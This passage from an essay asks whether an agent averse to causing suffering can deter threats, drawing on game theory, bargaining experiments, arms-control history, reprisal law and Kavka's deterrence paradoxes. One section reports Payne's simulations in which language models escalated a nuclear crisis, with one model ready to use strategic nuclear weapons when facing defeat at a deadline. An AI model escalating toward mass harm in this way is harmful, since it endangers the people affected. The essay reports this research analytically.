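Up to 0.4, altruism reduces the temptation faster than it reduces the punishment. Above 0.45, the neighbours begin to refuse, and the punishment collapses. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the temptation falls by half, but the punishment falls by almost four-fifths. With this *δ*, the island stays clean only if *θ* is between about 0.31 and 0.49 or is exactly 1.

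When the islanders are more patient, a wider range of altruism keeps the island clean. At a *δ* of 0.6, any level from 0 to about 0.74 works. But Povey proves that levels just short of 1 fail however patient the islanders are, as long as they discount the future at all. If all distances are equally likely, the level of altruism that works for the widest range of *δ* is about 42 per cent. Other distributions can give a different level, but never one below about 38 per cent.

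Stark suggested nearly the opposite in a later work that Povey quotes. He thought a little altruism could leave a group worse off than none, whereas very high levels would almost always help. Each pattern can occur in some games, so neither gives a general rule about how much altruism is too much.

### One selfish islander among altruists

A "No" in the table means only that someone will sometimes throw a bottle. Islanders with a *θ* of 0.8 throw at most one bottle in five even if nobody ever punishes them, because they throw only when the burden of the walk exceeds 0.8. Selfish islanders who punish every offence throw almost as many, because the threat of punishment deters them only up to a burden of 0.82. A community of strong altruists is therefore about as clean as a selfish one that punishes every offence.

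Altruists do much worse if they deal with someone who doesn't share their values. Povey gives everyone the same *θ*, but his conditions can be applied to a single selfish newcomer. Among selfish neighbours, the newcomer throws only if the walk costs more than 0.82. Among neighbours with a *θ* of 0.6, who punish on 59 per cent of turns, he throws if it costs more than 0.49. Among neighbours with a *θ* of 0.8, he throws if it costs more than 0.20, which is true of four walks in five.

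Altruism does not harm the neighbours' dealings with each other, because they are hardly tempted and mild punishments are enough to restrain them. The newcomer faces the same mild punishments but is fully tempted, so they deter the newcomer less. Povey's willingness effect therefore matters more to a suffering-averse agent than his overall result, since the threateners it worries about have fewer scruples.

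Povey's islanders are also unusually good at sticking to their plans. Once someone has thrown a bottle, punishing him only adds more litter, and everyone might prefer to forgive him and start again. Povey acknowledges this possibility of "letting bygones be bygones" in an earlier version of the work, *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism* (2011), and assumes that the community resists it. If it could not, selfish islanders would have trouble carrying out the punishment too, just as Bob had no reason to press his button once his money was gone.

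### From altruism to an aversion to suffering

The altruists in these models care about the wrongdoer's welfare as a whole, while a suffering-averse agent cares about suffering, whoever experiences it. The difference matters most for punishments that cause little suffering. An altruist is reluctant to impose a fine because it leaves the offender with less money, but a suffering-averse agent is not reluctant if the offender can easily afford it. The models therefore overstate how reluctant a suffering-averse agent would be to punish when a painless penalty would be enough.

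These models understate the reluctance to punish when retaliation also harms bystanders. Every bottle on Povey's island lands in the offender's garden, so a neighbour has only the offender to feel sorry for. If each bottle also hit two people next door, a neighbour who cared about all three would need a much stronger reason to throw it. Retaliation in Baumann's Cold War example would harm bystanders on a far larger scale.

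The severity effect mostly disappears when the threatener is ruthless, because it depends on the offender being altruistic. A ruthless threatener takes no comfort in someone else being saved a walk, so it feels the full effect of any retaliation. This helps the suffering-averse agent, provided it can bring itself to retaliate.

The social pressure that makes Povey's neighbours punish would also work differently depending on the islander's aversion to suffering. An islander who gives suffering only finite weight might throw a bottle to avoid becoming the next target. One who follows a rule against causing suffering would refuse, even if that meant becoming the target. A community that punished refusal would then have to punish the people whose scruples it wanted to overcome, without gaining any extra deterrence.

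### A destructive option in the laboratory

If the power to hurt others helps a lot in bargaining, people who have it should do clearly better than people who don't. Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, tested this with 742 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour platform. Pairs of anonymous players had 60 seconds to divide 100 tokens by sending each other proposals. If they failed to agree, each received a fallback payment of 30 to 60 tokens, which both knew in advance. They played 11 rounds with different fallback payments, and the experimenters reshuffled the pairs after each round.

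Some groups played only this game. In others, one member of each pair could respond to failed talks by pressing a red button that cut the other player's payment to zero and the presser's to 9 tokens. A third version also let the player with the button activate it during the talks, which set off a flashing warning on the other player's screen. A player who activated the button still didn't have to press it afterwards.

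Pressing the button always cost the holder money and could not influence later rounds, so backward induction predicts that nobody would press it and that it would make no difference. 85 per cent of holders never pressed it, but the others did so often enough to make it a real danger, and roughly one failed negotiation in ten ended with the button being pressed. Holders were most likely to press it when their own fallback was small and the other player's was large, because pressing then cost them little and did the most damage.

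Averaged over all the rounds, players with the button earned 0.6 tokens less than players in the same role without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The players facing them earned 2.5 tokens less, which was clearly not due to chance. Results were similar in the version with the warning light, where button holders made no significant gain and the players facing them lost substantially.

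Holders did get better terms when the two sides reached a deal. They lost this advantage partly because some of them pressed the button, and partly because the deals were often bad. When the two fallback payments added up to more than 100 tokens, the pair would have earned more without a deal. In those rounds, the button made agreement about 10 percentage points more likely, and 24 points more likely if there was also a warning light. It did not make agreement more likely in rounds where a deal would have benefited both sides.

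The button was useful in one type of round, though the averages obscure this. When the holder's fallback was 30 and the other player's was 60, the holder gained 1.8 tokens and the other player lost 7.4. With the warning light, the holder gained 6.7 and the other player lost 9.8. Nash's formula predicts a much larger gain for a binding threat. It gives the holder 35 tokens without the button. If both sides were certain that the holder would press it after a failure to agree, the disagreement point would be 9 for the holder and 0 for the other player, and the holder would get 54.5. One would expect a smaller gain if the threat was believable but far from certain, though the players' attachment to roughly equal splits may also have contributed.

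These results are mildly encouraging for a suffering-averse agent. Giving up the destructive option would have cost the average holder nothing. But facing it cost the other player 2.5 tokens, about a twentieth of an even split, and the experiment can't show whether a second button would have prevented this, because only one player had one. It is therefore a better test of the value of threats than of counter-threats. Heinicke and colleagues also note that their players were not experienced negotiators, and that the option might work differently when people meet repeatedly and can build reputations.

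### Threats sent as messages

*Credible Threats*, a draft paper by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), comes closer to testing counter-threats. The experiment involved 294 people in 16 sessions at Virginia Tech. In one version of the game, the first player could share, which gave her $7 and the second player $13, or grab. If she grabbed, the second player could accept $3 and leave her with $17, or punish her and leave both with nothing. Other versions kept this structure but varied the cost of punishing from $1 to $5. In half the sessions, the second player could send a message before the first player made her final choice.

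Even without messages, second players punished 30 per cent of grabs, although they gained nothing by it and had a new opponent in the next round. In the simplest form of the game, they punished 65 per cent of grabs when it cost them $1, 38 per cent when it cost $3 and 8 per cent when it cost $5. A suffering-averse agent also wants to avoid causing suffering, so it should behave like a player facing a higher cost.

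Allowing messages raised the rate of sharing from 41 to 58 per cent. The overall rate of punishment stayed at 30 per cent, but the content of the message mattered a great deal. About 54 per cent of messages contained a threat to punish. The results in the simplest form of the game were as follows.

| Message from the second player | First player shares | Second player punishes a grab |
|---|---|---|
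| A threat to punish | 66% | 43% |
| Anything else | 46% | 18% |

Some of this difference in punishment may reflect who chose to make threats. Second players wrote their own messages, and those already inclined to punish may have been more likely to threaten it. The difference therefore doesn't prove that making a threat increases a person's willingness to carry it out.

Dufwenberg and colleagues think that it does, because of anger. In their model, people become frustrated when they get less than they expected, and frustrated people want to hurt whoever is responsible. Suppose the second player threatens to punish and expects the threat to work. He expects $13, but if the first player grabs anyway, he can get at most $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − *k* × 10 × 17 to him, where *k* measures how much frustration makes him resent the other player's $17. Punishing is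 worth 0, so he punishes if *k* is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he had expected her to grab all along, he would not be frustrated and would accept the $3. The threat raises his expectations, which gives him a reason to carry it out.

Not everyone has this source of credibility. If *k* is zero, frustration never leads to punishment, however confidently the threat was made. Someone who dislikes hurting others would need even more anger to punish. Consistent with this, second players who rated themselves as more altruistic in a survey at the end of the experiment had punished less often, and there was weaker evidence that they had also made fewer threats. Dufwenberg and colleagues warn against reading too much into these answers, because most people described themselves in similarly flattering terms.

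The experiment suggests that a bluff may sometimes be believed. In the simplest form of the game without messages, first players put the chance of punishment at 41 per cent on average, close to the 38 per cent that second players reported planning. With messages, first players expected punishment 60 per cent of the time, but second players planned it only 45 per cent of the time. Players in the nuclear-option experiment also overestimated punishment. They guessed that holders would press the button after about 17 per cent of failed talks, or 24 per cent in the version with the warning light, but holders pressed it after only about one in ten in both versions.

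People in these experiments thus took threats more seriously than they needed to. But they were dealing with strangers and could not tell a gentle opponent from a vengeful one, so a gentle person's threat could be credible because other people were willing to punish. An agent known to be averse to suffering could not count on this.

### Language models in conflict games

Large language models, AI systems that produce text, are easier to tell apart. Researchers can run the same model through many games to see whether it behaves consistently, and so could its opponents. An earlier study by Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), which Payne (2026) summarises in *AI Arms and Influence*, entered several models in evolutionary tournaments, in which players that score well become more common and the others die out. The models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do better if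 they cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by defecting while the other cooperates.

Across nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which proved "catastrophic in hostile environments". Anthropic's Claude was more flexible.

The result supports the claim that unconditional cooperation is dangerous among exploiters. OpenAI's models did so badly because they kept cooperating when others did not. The result doesn't show that an agent has to be ruthless to survive, because a player that never defects first can still retaliate. A suffering-averse agent could easily follow such a policy in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting only withholds a benefit or takes some points.

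Payne's 2026 study simulated a nuclear crisis in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

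GPT-5.2 did much better in games with a deadline. It won none of its open-ended games against the other models but 75 per cent of those with a time limit. Against Claude, it lost all three open-ended games and won all three with deadlines. This record fits Payne's description of one model as seemingly passive in open-ended scenarios but ready to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline.

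The win rates are consistent with the other models having taken advantage of GPT-5.2's restraint, but they don't establish it. They come from only four open-ended games and eight with deadlines, and a cautious player could lose by missing its own opportunities even if its opponents never noticed its caution. The deadline games also suggest that the restraint was not a fixed aversion to causing harm, since an agent with an absolute rule would have kept to it when time was running out.

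Other findings from the same games cast doubt on whether credible counter-threats are reliable protection. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. When both sides had high credibility, the conflict sped up instead of settling into mutual deterrence. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence. If opponents behave like this, a suffering-averse agent gives up less by not threatening them, because its threats would often have made matters worse. But it still would not be safe, since nothing in these results suggests that such opponents would leave a peaceful rival alone.

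These findings may not apply to people. Payne notes that in an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in his own study faced no real losses, and their scenarios centered on a confrontation between two nuclear powers. He ran only 21 games, so a few different results would have changed the win rates considerably. Newer models have also replaced the three he tested, so his figures don't show how current ones would play.

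## Counter-threats that cause no suffering

The argument's second premise is that effective counter-threats cause suffering. This is false if a painless penalty is severe enough to deter the threatener. Whether the target can impose such a penalty depends on what the threatener values and who would suffer if the threatener lost it.

### Suffering and set-back interests

Suffering is a bad experience, so only a being that can feel can suffer. Setting back someone's interests means leaving them with less of something they want or benefit from, whether or not they feel anything. The two often go together, but a dentist who drills a tooth causes pain while serving the patient's interests. A thief who empties a bank account its owner has forgotten sets back the owner's interests without causing any pain.

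Deterrence works through interests: the prospect of losing $2,000 can deter Alice whether she would weep over the money or shrug.

Counter-threats that cause no suffering help only an agent whose scruples are about suffering. An agent that objected to every setback to other people's interests would be reluctant to impose even a fine that nobody felt. A suffering-averse agent may also have other values, such as respect for property, that count against taking things. In that case, those values prevent it from retaliating, rather than its aversion to suffering.

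### Taking property, ending trade and blocking projects

The simplest penalty that causes no suffering is to destroy something the threatener owns. With no suffering to count, the suffering-averse Bob's threshold for retaliating falls from $2,200 to $1,000, the same as for a Bob who is indifferent to suffering, so his aversion no longer changes the outcome.

Seizing property can work even better than destroying it. If Bob could take the $2,000 instead of destroying it, again at a cost of $1,000, he would come out $1,000 ahead. He would then retaliate even in a single encounter with no reputation to protect, so backward induction would support his counter-threat instead of undermining it. But someone who profits from seizing money might do so without provocation. If Alice expects to lose the money anyway, she gains nothing by leaving Bob alone. Bob therefore has to convince her that he would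 not take it unprovoked, and a reputation for scruples helps him do that.

Bob can also stop trading with Alice. Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that threatening someone rules out future trade with them, so a threatener loses more by threatening a good trading partner. Suppose trade with Bob is worth $300 a year to Alice for the next ten years. Ignoring discounting, losing it costs her $3,000, well above the $500 penalty that would make a $1,000 demand no longer worthwhile. But if she can earn $250 a year by trading with someone else instead, she loses only $500 in total, which is just enough.

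If Bob stops trading with Alice, he loses his own share of the gains, but he may want to stop anyway because she has threatened him once and may do it again. Ending trade also suits an agent with strict rules against harming others. Alice ends up no worse off than if Bob had always left her alone, so by the baseline that defines extortion, he has not harmed her.

Blocking a project can do a lot of damage at little expense. If Alice is planning a $50,000 development that depends on one small plot of land, Bob might stop it by buying the plot for $1,000. He can also offer to sell her the plot once she withdraws her threat, which gives her a continuing reason to back down. This requires Alice to have a project that Bob can block.

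### What different threateners have to lose

Painless retaliation works best against a threatener that wants resources and feels nothing. A shell company that owns only investments comes close, provided nobody depends on it for a living. Bob can destroy its holdings as readily as a ruthless agent could, so the deterrence asymmetry disappears. Suppose he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the loss would cause suffering he prices at $1,200. This raises his expected costs by $120, from $1,000 to $1,120, and he retaliates if the benefit is greater than that. An agent with an absolute rule can't make this calculation and has to decide how much risk its rule allows.

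Most real threateners are people or groups of people, who can suffer when they lose resources. If a country loses its grain supply, its people go hungry, and an agent that counts the suffering it causes must count their hunger, however indirectly it caused it. This is the main objection to treating economic penalties as painless, but how strong it is depends on what people lose. Suppose a community can give up $1,000 worth of luxuries without distress, and every further $100 it loses causes one unit of suffering. If Bob prices each unit at $100, taking $1,000 adds nothing to his costs, taking $2,000 adds $1,000, and taking $3,000 adds $2,000. He can still deter a $1,000 demand painlessly, because that takes a penalty of only $500. If he instead followed an absolute rule against causing suffering, he could take up to $1,000 but no more. If that rule also counted mild disappointment as suffering,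 he could hardly penalise any human being, but it would also get in the way of ordinary acts such as declining an invitation.

A population is also made up of many agents, and those who decide to make a threat may lose little when everyone else goes hungry. General deprivation would then cause a lot of suffering but barely deter them. Bob would do better to target the decision-makers' own fortunes, though they might anticipate this and put their money into a business whose workers would go hungry if it failed.

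A threatener with little to lose is harder to deter. For example, Bob can't take $500 from someone who owns $300. If the threatener can suffer, only a ruthless target could still deter it, by threatening to hurt it, so a suffering-averse target is again at a disadvantage. If it can't suffer, neither target can deter it, and the averse one is no worse off than the ruthless one. Baumann suggests making sure all agents are "vulnerable" or risk-averse enough for deterrence to work on them. One way would be to give a poor threatener an income that stops if it threatens anyone, though other people might then pretend to be dangerous to get the same income.

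A threatener that wants suffering for its own sake might enjoy carrying out its threat and want payment for holding back. Bob can still respond if causing suffering uses up resources. If the threatener spends $100 on each unit of suffering, destroying $2,000 of its money prevents 20 units. If Bob values preventing each unit at $100, this is worth $2,000 to him and costs him $1,000, so he would do it even if it brought him no other benefit. He would not if he were indifferent to suffering. Hurting bystanders instead would give this threatener some of what it wants.

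Here the averse agent's counter-threat is more credible, but it may not deter the threatener. Bob has reason to destroy the money whether or not the threatener holds back, so the threatener may see no point in holding back.

A suffering-averse agent may also care little about goods such as wealth, beauty or other people's pleasure, in which case it loses little by destroying them. Suppose that retaliating costs $1,000 in goods and prevents an expected 6 units of suffering, and that the agent counts each unit as a $100 loss. An agent that values goods at their full price doesn't retaliate, because the $600 benefit is less than the $1,000 cost. An agent that values them at a fifth of their price does retaliate, because it counts the cost as only $200. The averse agent would also burn a threatener's art collection without the regret that might stop an art lover, so its counter-threat may be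 more credible than an ordinary agent's.

But money can also relieve suffering. If $100 spent elsewhere would prevent one unit of suffering, the $1,000 would prevent ten, and the agent should keep it. So an agent that cares little about goods sacrifices little by retaliating only if it can't put those goods to better use.

### When the asymmetry survives

The asymmetry remains in full if the target can take nothing the threatener values without causing suffering, but a target willing to cause suffering could deter the threatener. A partial asymmetry remains if the target can take something painlessly, but not enough to deter the threatener. Let *V* be what the threatener would lose if the target took everything it could take painlessly, and *p* the probability the threatener assigns to this. Let *D* be the size of the demand, and *k* what the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat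 even if the target didn't retaliate. By Baumann's rule of thumb, extortion stops being attractive once *pV* is at least *D* − *k*. If *pV* is smaller, but painful retaliation would be enough to deter the threatener, the target's unwillingness to cause suffering puts it at a disadvantage.

Painless penalties can deter Alice even if they are usually smaller than the harm she threatens, because that harm does not appear in this condition. The penalty only has to outweigh what she hopes to gain, which may be far less than what Bob stands to lose.

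The greater problem is that Alice can ask for more. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann leaves open what happens when threateners choose the size of their threats and demands, but his ratios partly answer this. He thinks Bob might well pay $10 to protect his fortune, but that demanding $9,000 would be unreasonable because paying would be almost as bad as having the threat carried out. By his thresholds, a demand works well only if it is larger than Alice's possible loss and smaller than half of Bob's. If Bob is certain to retaliate and retaliating costs him $1,000, the results are as follows.

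| Bob's painless penalty | Demands that could still work |
|---|---|
| None available | $500 to $5,000 |
| $2,000 | $2,500 to $5,500 |
| $4,000 | $4,500 to $5,500 |
| $5,000 | None |

A $2,000 penalty protects Bob from small demands but might lead Alice to make a larger one. A $5,000 penalty, half the damage her button does, rules out every demand. In Nash's model, by contrast, a smaller penalty always means worse terms for Bob, because each dollar he can make Alice lose improves his settlement by 50 cents.

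A smaller penalty can also deter more than a larger one if it is more likely to be carried out. If Alice is 90 per cent sure that Bob would take $2,000 from her painlessly, she expects to lose $1,800. If he threatens something so horrible that she would pay $20,000 to avoid it, but she thinks there is only a one-in-twenty chance that he would do it, she expects to lose the equivalent of $1,000, so the painless threat deters her more. The painless threat may take more resources to prepare, however, if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that threats of harm generally give more leverage for the same resources.

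### Weapons the United States gave up

States have sometimes given up one form of retaliation and relied on others. None of the alternatives was painless, so these cases can show whether deterrence requires retaliation in kind, but not whether it can work without the threat of suffering.

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced all biological weapons. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he said these weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He limited biological research to defensive measures such as immunization. He also said the decision would not leave the country open to a surprise attack, because its intelligence agencies would keep watching other states' programs.

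Nixon's advisers already doubted that lethal biological weapons deterred anyone. In an October 1969 summary, National Security Council staff described them as "purely anti-population weapons" with no clearly defined military use. The victim of a covert attack might never find out who was responsible, and infecting the attacker's population in return would take too long to be effective. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make biological ones redundant. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep only defensive research.

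According to Time's *Banning the Germs*, the Pentagon had insisted the United States needed to develop chemical and biological weapons to match the Soviet Union. But if the staff were right, the country lost very little deterrence by giving up biological weapons, so the decision is weak evidence that a state can safely give up a counter-threat that works.

Chemical weapons were a harder choice, and Nixon kept them. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, recorded that the chemical program was meant to deter chemical attacks and to retaliate if deterrence failed. The National Security Council's staff had summarised both sides of the debate. Supporters thought that only a chemical capability would deter a chemical attack, and that a reply in kind would force the attacker's troops to wear cumbersome masks and protective clothing too.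 Opponents thought that nuclear weapons were enough, and that a nuclear threat would be more credible if the United States had no chemical weapons, presumably because it would then have no milder reply available.

According to the National Security Council's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, written for a meeting that month, the United States would still have nuclear weapons without chemical weapons, and the enemy would still be uncertain about what the United States could do. Preparing to answer a large chemical attack on the same scale would have cost at least $2–3 billion. The Defense Department thought deterrence required much less, because a potential enemy could not be sure how much the United States had.

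In May 1991, Bush renounced chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation", from the day an international ban came into force (Bush, 1991, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the chief Soviet negotiator had already said in 1989 that Moscow was prepared to eliminate all its chemical weapons. Bush thus gave up retaliation in kind while the main rival was offering to give up the weapons that such retaliation was supposed to deter.

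The United States also kept its nuclear weapons, which could cause far more suffering than the ones it gave up. A suffering-averse target has no such substitute. It also can't make a severe threat more credible by giving up a milder one, since nobody would expect it to carry out either threat.

### Reprisals against civilians

The law of war addresses retaliation that hurts innocent people. Moir (2024), in *Reserving the objectionable*, defines a belligerent reprisal as an act that would normally break the laws of war, but that the law accepts as a response to an enemy's violation if it aims to end that violation or prevent others. Article 51(6) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, bans reprisal attacks on civilians.

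Britain ratified the Protocol in January 1998 but kept an exception. *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998), a notice from the International Committee of the Red Cross, contains its statement. If an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, Britain would consider itself entitled to take measures that the Protocol otherwise prohibits, solely to make the enemy stop. It would give a formal warning first, and only the highest level of government could authorise the measures. The measures would have to be proportionate, end when the violations ended, and respect the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

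The minister Tony Lloyd told the House of Commons that the statement reserved "our right to threaten reprisals" and described the measures as a last resort (Hansard, 1998). Britain was thus trying to keep the counter-threat while making its use very unlikely. Moir argues that the exception is invalid because it conflicts with the Protocol's purpose of protecting civilians, but acknowledges that no state has objected to it (*Reprisals Against Enemy Civilians, the Object and Purpose of Additional Protocol I*, Lieber Institute, 2024).

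The United States never ratified the Protocol, partly because of its position on reprisals, according to the New Paradigms Forum's *Are Belligerent Reprisals against Civilians Legal?*. A 2021 Just Security article quotes Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, who objected in 1987 that renouncing even the option of such attacks "removes a significant deterrent" that protects civilians on all sides.

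The evidence for this deterrent is thin. Moir cites the lawyer G.I.A.D. Draper, who thought reprisals had worked more through fear than through use. But Moir adds that it is difficult to prove this fear prevented any violations. There is much wider agreement that carrying out reprisals leads to escalation. A state accused of a violation usually denies it, treats the reprisal as a fresh violation and responds with a reprisal of its own. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both justified escalating indiscriminate bombing as reprisals. According to Britain's own military manual, reprisals usually "inflict suffering upon innocent individuals".

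Other states have said they would rely on lawful responses. When diplomats negotiated the Protocol, Egypt, France, Germany and Italy affirmed a right to react to serious violations by means international law permits. The Just Security article similarly argues that the United States could answer an attack on civilians by striking the attacker's military forces and leaders. American commanders would be more likely to carry out such orders, which would make the threat more credible. The article also argues that autocratic leaders would fear these strikes more than attacks on their own civilians.

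Just Security offers no data for either claim, but both are plausible. A milder counter-threat can deter more if the threatener is more confident that the target would carry it out, and a ruler who cares little about his people loses little when they suffer. Killing civilians could then be the cruellest form of retaliation and also a poor deterrent. But strikes on soldiers and leaders also cause suffering, so an agent with an absolute rule against causing suffering would have to reject them as well.

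## Whether a good agent can intend a retaliation it thinks wrong

If no painless penalty is large enough, a target may be able to deter a threatener only by threatening a retaliation it thinks wrong. If the target sincerely intended to retaliate, the threatener would probably hold back and nobody would suffer. Philosophers writing about nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s asked whether a good agent could sincerely form such an intention. Gregory Kavka argued that in some situations a good agent ought to form it but can't.

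### The Special Deterrent Situation

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nuclear power, N, that believes only the threat of nuclear retaliation will reliably stop its rival from attacking or blackmailing it. N is confident that the threat will work if N intends to carry it out, but fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. N also knows that retaliating after a devastating surprise attack would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps destroy the human race.

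Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. An agent is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the offence occurs.
2. Having this intention would very probably prevent the offence.
3. The harms are very large, and the balance of expected good and harm strongly favours having the intention.
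4. If the offence occurred anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

The condition about the balance of good and harm comes from Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987). His original version required only that the retaliation do about as much harm as the offence, or less.

Suppose an attack would cause 1,000 units of suffering, and retaliation would cause another 800. The chance of an attack is 50 per cent if the target doesn't intend to retaliate and 1 per cent if it does. The intention therefore reduces expected suffering from 500 units to 18, which is 1 per cent of the combined 1,800. But if the attack happens and the two sides will never meet again, retaliating adds 800 units of suffering and prevents none. A target that wants as little suffering as possible therefore has very strong reasons both to intend retaliation and not to carry it out.

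### Three principles and three paradoxes

Kavka assumes that people should do whatever has the best expected consequences when three things are true: enormous harm is at stake, people will probably suffer serious injustice otherwise, and the act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He worded this assumption so that people who think some acts are always wrong, such as deliberately killing the innocent, could accept it. It never requires them to do such an act, though it may require them to run a small risk of doing one. In the example, that risk is one in a hundred.

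The target should therefore form the intention to retaliate. This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious. If a would-be murderer fails only because his victim has a fatal heart attack first, most people think he is as bad as a murderer. The same seems true of conditional intentions. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is no better because the neighbour stays polite. Yet in a Special Deterrent Situation, it seems right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

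Kavka explains this by pointing out that most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it works, the occasion for acting on it never arises. The agent can want to have the intention without wanting to do what it intends.

Kavka's next paradox contradicts the Right-Good Principle, which holds that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation. Forming the intention to retaliate is right in this case, and a vengeful person could form it, but Kavka argues that a rational and morally good person could not, because their virtue would prevent it.

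If a good agent should intend to retaliate but can't form that intention, it apparently should try to become an agent that can, for example one that cares more about revenge than about innocent lives. This contradicts the Virtue Preservation Principle, that it is wrong to make oneself less virtuous on purpose. By the same reasoning, an agent already vengeful enough to deter an attack should not reform.

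Thomas Nagel called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity incoherent, because an agent justified in doing so would be keeping its integrity. Kavka replies that a person can lose virtue without doing anything wrong, by starting a process he expects to make him a worse person later. He admits that people have mixed reactions to this. They suspect someone who refuses to try to corrupt himself of caring too much about his own purity, and they wonder whether someone who succeeds was ever fully virtuous. They tend to most admire someone who sincerely tries and fails.

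### Why resolve is not enough

The claim that a good agent can't intend a retaliation it thinks wrong matters most for credibility. Kavka derives it from how the agent regards the moral reasons against retaliating, which it knows to be conclusive. If it doesn't treat them as conclusive reasons for itself, it isn't morally good. If it does but is disposed to retaliate anyway, it isn't rational, because it is disposed to act against what it judges it has most reason to do. An agent that is both rational and good therefore can't have the intention.

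A good agent could still vow to retaliate. But Kavka thinks this would only be an attempt to form the intention, since a rational intention has to rest on reasons for doing the act, not on the benefits of having the intention. Even if the attack would cause ten times as much suffering, the agent would have far more reason to want the intention but no more reason to carry it out.

This makes the lack of credibility a matter of logic or psychology instead of strategy. In the Alice and Bob game, Bob's problem was that pressing his button would do him more harm than good, so having a reputation to protect could solve it. The target in a Special Deterrent Situation already knows which policy would be best but cannot adopt it. A threatener who knows that the target is rational and good can work this out without knowing anything about the target's plans.

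An agent that gives suffering a finite weight faces this difficulty only if retaliating would do more harm than good, while an agent with a rule against causing suffering faces it whenever retaliation would hurt anyone.

In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) argues that anger makes it possible for a rational and good agent to intend a retaliation she thinks wrong. Imagining the attack makes her want revenge, and in that frame of mind she decides that she would retaliate. The decision is really hers because her anger comes from her attachment to what the attack would destroy. Opponents are deterred because they can see that she is capable of such anger.

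Kroon accepts that an agent who stayed rational after a real attack would not retaliate. On his account, deterrence relies on the visible chance that she would not stay rational. He also concedes that people often overestimate what they would do, as when a violent film fills them with bravado, and that imagined anger on behalf of an ally is an especially poor guide to how they would act. A suffering-averse agent's anger would also have to overcome its horror at the suffering retaliation would cause. Its counter-threat would be credible only to the extent that its scruples seemed likely to give way.

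### Pretending to have the intention

Deterrence depends on what the threatener believes, so the target could bluff. In the example, a successful bluff is better than a sincere intention because a bluffing target doesn't add to the suffering if the attack happens anyway.

| What the target does | Chance of attack | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no counter-threat | 50% | 500 |
| Sincerely intends to retaliate | 1% | 18 |
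| Bluffs, and the threatener believes it | 1% | 10 |
| Bluffs, and the threatener sees through it | 50% | 500 |

An agent that can choose between bluffing and sincerely intending to retaliate should bluff only if the chance of exposure is below about 1.6 per cent. But an agent that can't form the intention has to choose between bluffing and making no counter-threat. Even with a 20 per cent chance of exposure, the expected suffering is 108 units if it bluffs and 500 if it makes no counter-threat.

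Kavka agrees that bluffing is generally promising and concludes that there are few real Special Deterrent Situations. But bluffing is likely to fail if the target lies badly, is a group that must decide collectively, or faces a shrewd threatener who knows it well. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, makes the last condition explicit by assuming that the threatener can see the target's character. Hiding its plans would not help such a target, because the threatener can predict from its values what it would do.

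A bluffing government also has to deceive its own forces. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) discusses Jeff McMahan's objection that its soldiers would then have the intention its leaders refuse to form. Dworkin replies that the soldiers intend only to obey orders. But a soldier who would obey an order to bomb a city is willing to bomb it, so the government still relies on others being willing to do what it thinks wrong.

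The Wrongful Intentions Principle does not forbid bluffing, because a bluffer does not intend to do the wrongful act. Only the strictest of the three forms of suffering aversion rules out bluffing.

### Rejecting the intention

In his 1987 book, Kavka restates the paradox about intention as three claims that can't all be true: retaliating would be wrong, forming the intention to retaliate is permissible, and forming an intention to do something wrong is itself wrong. He thinks the US Catholic bishops apparently endorsed all three in their pastoral letter on nuclear weapons.

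The philosopher Anthony Kenny concludes that intending a wrongful retaliation is also wrong. According to Kroon, Kenny thinks that even being willing to retaliate against innocent people is gravely immoral. This position is consistent, and it means that a good agent has no duty to form an intention it can't form. It suits an agent with a rule against causing suffering, and suits an agent with the strictest form of suffering aversion even better, but neither gains any power to deter. An agent that gives suffering a finite weight has little reason to accept Kenny's view, because it would have to tolerate 500 units of expected suffering when a different policy would reduce that to 18.

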